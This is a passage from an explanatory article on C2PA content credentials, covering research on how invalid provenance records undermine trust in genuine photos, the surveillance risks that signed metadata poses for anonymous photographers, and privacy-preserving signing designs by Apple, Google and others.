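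Feng and colleagues concluded that participants confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the picture. An old editing program can break the record, but participants treated a broken record as a fault in the photograph. Two of the researchers, including Andy Parsons of the Content Authenticity Initiative, have promoted this technology at Adobe, so they had little reason to look for an unfavourable result.

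The experiment is an early one, and asking people to rate the same items twice may have encouraged them to change their answers. It also tested visible signs of an incomplete or invalid record, which are more conspicuous than a missing label and might arouse more suspicion. But if labels marked real pictures instead of fakes, the implied authenticity effect could reverse, and unlabelled photographs would lose some of the trust they seem to gain from AI labels.

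A platform can reduce the damage from broken records by wording its labels carefully, though this doesn't help pictures that have no label. For a photograph whose record stops at an old editing program, "Captured with a camera, later edits unknown" would be fairer than "invalid credentials". But the platform should still warn viewers if the signature doesn't match the file, because that can be a sign of tampering.

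### Proof without a name

For some photographers, signing a picture is riskier than leaving it unsigned. Suppose a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, and its owner posts a birthday picture under their own name and a protest picture anonymously. Anyone who compares the two certificates can tell that the same camera took both. The police could then get the owner's name from the birthday picture, even if it isn't in the protest picture's metadata.

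WITNESS examined such dangers in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), which summarises the argument, metadata trails, signed certificates and statements of identity make credentials useful, but without safeguards they can also help governments identify people and control what they publish. Journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are among the most exposed.

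The study describes seven hostile scenarios and groups the ways harm could arise into regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. A law that required every photographer to sign under a verified name would be regulatory misuse. A camera app that added the user's name by default, without making this obvious, would be an implementation failure. Around thirty experts reviewed the scenarios, which describe possible harms but don't show how often they have happened. WITNESS wants limits in place before the technology spreads because they would be harder to add afterwards.

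Mahsa Alimardani, who has documented how people dismissed real photographs from Iran as AI-generated, told the Geneva meeting that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure". This is compatible with her call for cameras to record provenance by default, because an Iranian witness needs to prove that a camera took the picture but doesn't need to reveal whose camera it was.

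Engineers can separate those two facts. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes methods ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity, and gives the example of a photographer who documents abuses and wants to disclose only their affiliation with a news agency. The agency could sign the picture in its own name after checking the original, though this wouldn't help a bystander with no ties to a news agency.

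Bystanders with a supported phone can use Apple's approach too. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, and Apple designed the system so that outsiders can't tell whether two images came from the same device. C2PA doesn't require a permanent link to one camera either, although Apple presents this as an advantage over C2PA. Google's Pixel 10, for example, uses a new key for each picture to keep pictures from being linked to the same phone.

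Both designs move some of the trust from the photographer to a company. InfoQ reports that developers questioned how far Apple's promise of anonymity depends on its own cloud service. A signature that hides the owner's name from viewers also doesn't protect a photographer if guards search the phone at a checkpoint, as they did in Iran in January 2026, because the pictures are still on it.

For now, signed originals may be more useful as evidence in disputes than as public labels. A photographer whose picture Meta had wrongly flagged could submit the signed original with the request for a review, and the reviewer could compare it with the post. Viewers would see no new label, so photographers without a signed original would not come under extra suspicion, but they would still need another way to win their own reviews.
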